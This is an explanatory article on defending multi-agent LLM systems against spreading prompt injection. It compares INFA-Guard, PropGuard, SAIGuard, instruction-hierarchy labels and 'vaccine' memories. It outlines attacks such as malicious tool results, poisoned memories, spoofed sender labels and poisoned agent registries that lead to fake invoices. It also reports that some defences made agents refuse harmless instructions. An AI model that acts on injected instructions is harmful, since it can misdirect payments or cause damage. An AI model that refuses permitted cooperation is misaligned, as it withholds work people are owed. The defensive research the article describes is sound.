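An agent can catch an infection only from a neighbour in the graph, so INFA-Guard treats an infected agent with only healthy neighbours as implausible. During training, the network receives this penalty for each agent:

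*p* × (1 − *a*)² × (1 − *b*)²

Here *p* is the agent's probability of infection, *a* is the highest attack probability among its neighbours and *b* is their highest infection probability. If the planner has *p* = 0.8 and both *a* and *b* are 0.1, the penalty is 0.8 × 0.81 × 0.81, or 0.52. If the network instead assigns the reader an attack probability of 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.006, because the planner's infection now has a likely source.

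INFA-Guard leaves all the channels open but replaces each attack agent with a copy of the agent that looks least like an attacker. It also uses a language model to remove harmful content from the infected agents' replies.

*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later compared INFA-Guard with its own defence, which traces an infection to its source, corrects it there and reruns the steps that depended on it. Both teams used GPT-4o-mini and randomly connected agents. The table gives the share of agents with wrong or harmful output after three rounds.

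| Attack | No defence (Zhou) | INFA-Guard (Zhou) | No defence (Yan) | INFA-Guard (Yan) | PropGuard (Yan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading prompts, common-sense questions | 59.3% | 23.3% | 44.7% | 28.7% | 18.3% |
| Misleading prompts, exam questions | 41.0% | 15.0% | 44.3% | 17.7% | 12.3% |
| Malicious tool results | 67.5% | 2.1% | 48.3% | 17.7% | 7.3% |
| Poisoned memories | 38.3% | 6.1% | 45.7% | 12.3% | 7.7% |

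INFA-Guard helped in both studies, but the second did not reproduce its best result, 2.1% for malicious tool results. Yan and colleagues had an interest in beating a rival method. The rates without any defence also don't match, so their tests must have differed in other ways.

INFA-Guard has to observe at least one round of conversation before it can act, and by then the payer might have sent the money. PropGuard can rerun a calculation, but it can't reverse a payment. Replacing an agent with a copy of another works best when all the agents answer the same question and vote, as in many of these tests. If INFA-Guard replaced the club's reader with a copy of the treasurer, no agent would be left to read the web. In the hiking chat, INFA-Guard couldn't replace Cole's agent, because only Cole can do that.

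### Labelling text by source

Messages can also carry labels that tell the model who sent them. In 2024, Lee and Tiwari proposed such labels for messages from other agents, and the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) reports that the labels significantly reduce the spread of injections. Models also learn in training to rank text by role. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the usual order as system prompt first, then user, conversation history and tool results. It adds that the same text can be information in one context and an instruction in another. If Ana asks her agent for a summary of her emails, it should only report a request it finds in one of them, but if she asks it to deal with her emails, it may need to act on that request.

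Those roles don't separate Ana from a stranger in a group chat. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes that software attach a level of authority to each instruction according to its source. Ana's instructions might get level 1, the club organiser's level 2 and Cole's level 3. If two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority.

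The test had 853 tasks, with instructions at up to 12 levels. In the coding tasks, for example, one instruction might call for two-space indents and another, at a different level, for four-space indents. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 42.7% of the tasks, GPT-5.4 39.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 33.2%. To pass a task, a model had to follow every winning instruction. The coding tasks had six on average, so a model that followed each one 90% of the time would pass only about 53% of those tasks.

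Still, some of the errors are worrying. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 each scored about eight percentage points lower on the coding tasks when the labels expressed the same ranking in a different way. More reasoning raised GPT-5.4's coding score from 15.5% to 60.9%, and newer models may do better still. Ana may also need only two levels, one for herself and one for everyone else, and OpenAI reported scores above 99% for GPT-5 on two-level tests. But the 12-level test contained no attacks, so it does not show whether models respect labels when an attacker tries to persuade them not to.

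Labels affect how models treat text, but they don't stop the text from influencing the answer. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), almost all the models tested preferred facts attributed to institutions. In a pilot described in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026), a small model answered 45 of 64 questions correctly. Adding five contradictory summaries to the labelled input lowered the score to 32, but it stayed at 45 when software kept the summaries out. The model often changed its answer when the researchers only swapped the order of the options, so the pilot is weak evidence about larger models.

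A label is also useless if the attacker can write it. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a mathematical argument for this. If Cole can produce exactly the text a model would see in a message from Ana, no model, however capable, can tell from that text which of them wrote it. The solution is to check the sender outside the conversation, for example with a code that only someone with a secret key can compute. Such a check would have exposed the false "Chris" in the Bau Lab's study.

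Even a genuine label identifies only the sender, and signed agent cards have the same limitation. In an AgentWorm attack, for example, the recommendation does come from the agent it names. RTW-A, the rule about the order of an agent's actions, relies less on the model because software outside the model enforces the restrictions.

### The cost to cooperation

Agents that distrust messages may also refuse reasonable requests from other agents. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) measured this in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. An attacker sent one agent a message meant to make the team cause an explosion. In a separate test, the researchers gave agents odd but harmless instructions and counted how many they followed.

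One study compared written warnings in the system prompt with "vaccines", which are false memories, given to the agent, of having handled a malicious message safely. Each had a passive version that taught the agent to be wary or refuse, and an active version that also taught it to stop the message from spreading.

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless odd instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
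| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive warning | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active warning | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The active vaccine and the two warnings gave about the same protection, with differences within the margin of error. They differed greatly in how much they reduced cooperation with harmless instructions. One version of GPT-4o followed 91.7% of these instructions without a defence and 16.7% with the active warning, while the vaccines left its cooperation almost unchanged. An example of a good response may teach a model what to refuse more precisely than a general warning does.

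These results come from one imaginary laboratory, 12 attack messages and OpenAI models from 2024 or earlier. Whether agents follow odd instructions is also an imperfect measure of teamwork, because some refusals are appropriate, though less so among colleagues than with strangers.

Later defences repair messages instead of cutting agents off, to preserve more useful work. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks each message before delivery. A small neural network, trained on normal conversations, simulates how the message would affect the receiver and the rest of the team. If the result looks abnormal, SAIGuard blocks the message if it came from outside, or asks the sending agent to rewrite it if it was internal. Across four kinds of attack, the average attack success rate fell from 34.6% to 5.4% and task accuracy rose from 63.8% to 89.8%. The best competing defence, which isolates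 suspicious agents, had an attack success rate of 16.5% and task accuracy of 80.1%.

PropGuard's results also favour repair. When Yan and colleagues replaced its repairs with simple removal, the share of tasks it protected from malicious tool results fell from 96.7% to 86.7%. But both studies measured performance during attacks, so they don't show how much these defences would disrupt a team of agents on an ordinary day, when nearly every message is harmless and most alarms could be false.

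### Agents from different organisations

MESA, INFA-Guard, PropGuard and SAIGuard all need someone who can observe the whole team of agents and change how it works. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government in August, examines what happens when nobody has that power. It distinguishes three settings. One organisation may govern all the agents, as in an insurer's internal claims system. Several organisations may share a platform with agreed rules. Or agents with unrelated owners may meet on the open internet, with no central authority.

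As a network of agents extends beyond a single organisation, other parties run more of its controls. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents*, a survey by Wibowo and Polyzos (2026), lists some of the shared services that open networks need, including registries where agents find one another and checks on the tools they use. Attackers can use either to reach an organisation, even one that is careful about its own security.

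If the club's reader finds booking agents through a public registry, an attacker who changes a hut's entry can direct the reader to a fake booking agent, which sends a normal-looking invoice. Even if the club guards all its own channels, only the registry's operator can correct the entry or control who may change it. A malicious update to a tool the reader uses could have the same effect.

Reid and colleagues identify who can act on each risk and which risks no existing body can handle. Their framework is an analysis and does not measure how well the controls work. In the hut example, the club still controls the payer. A limit on payees and amounts works wherever a false invoice comes from, but someone would have to confirm the account number by phone for a hut that isn't on the approved list.
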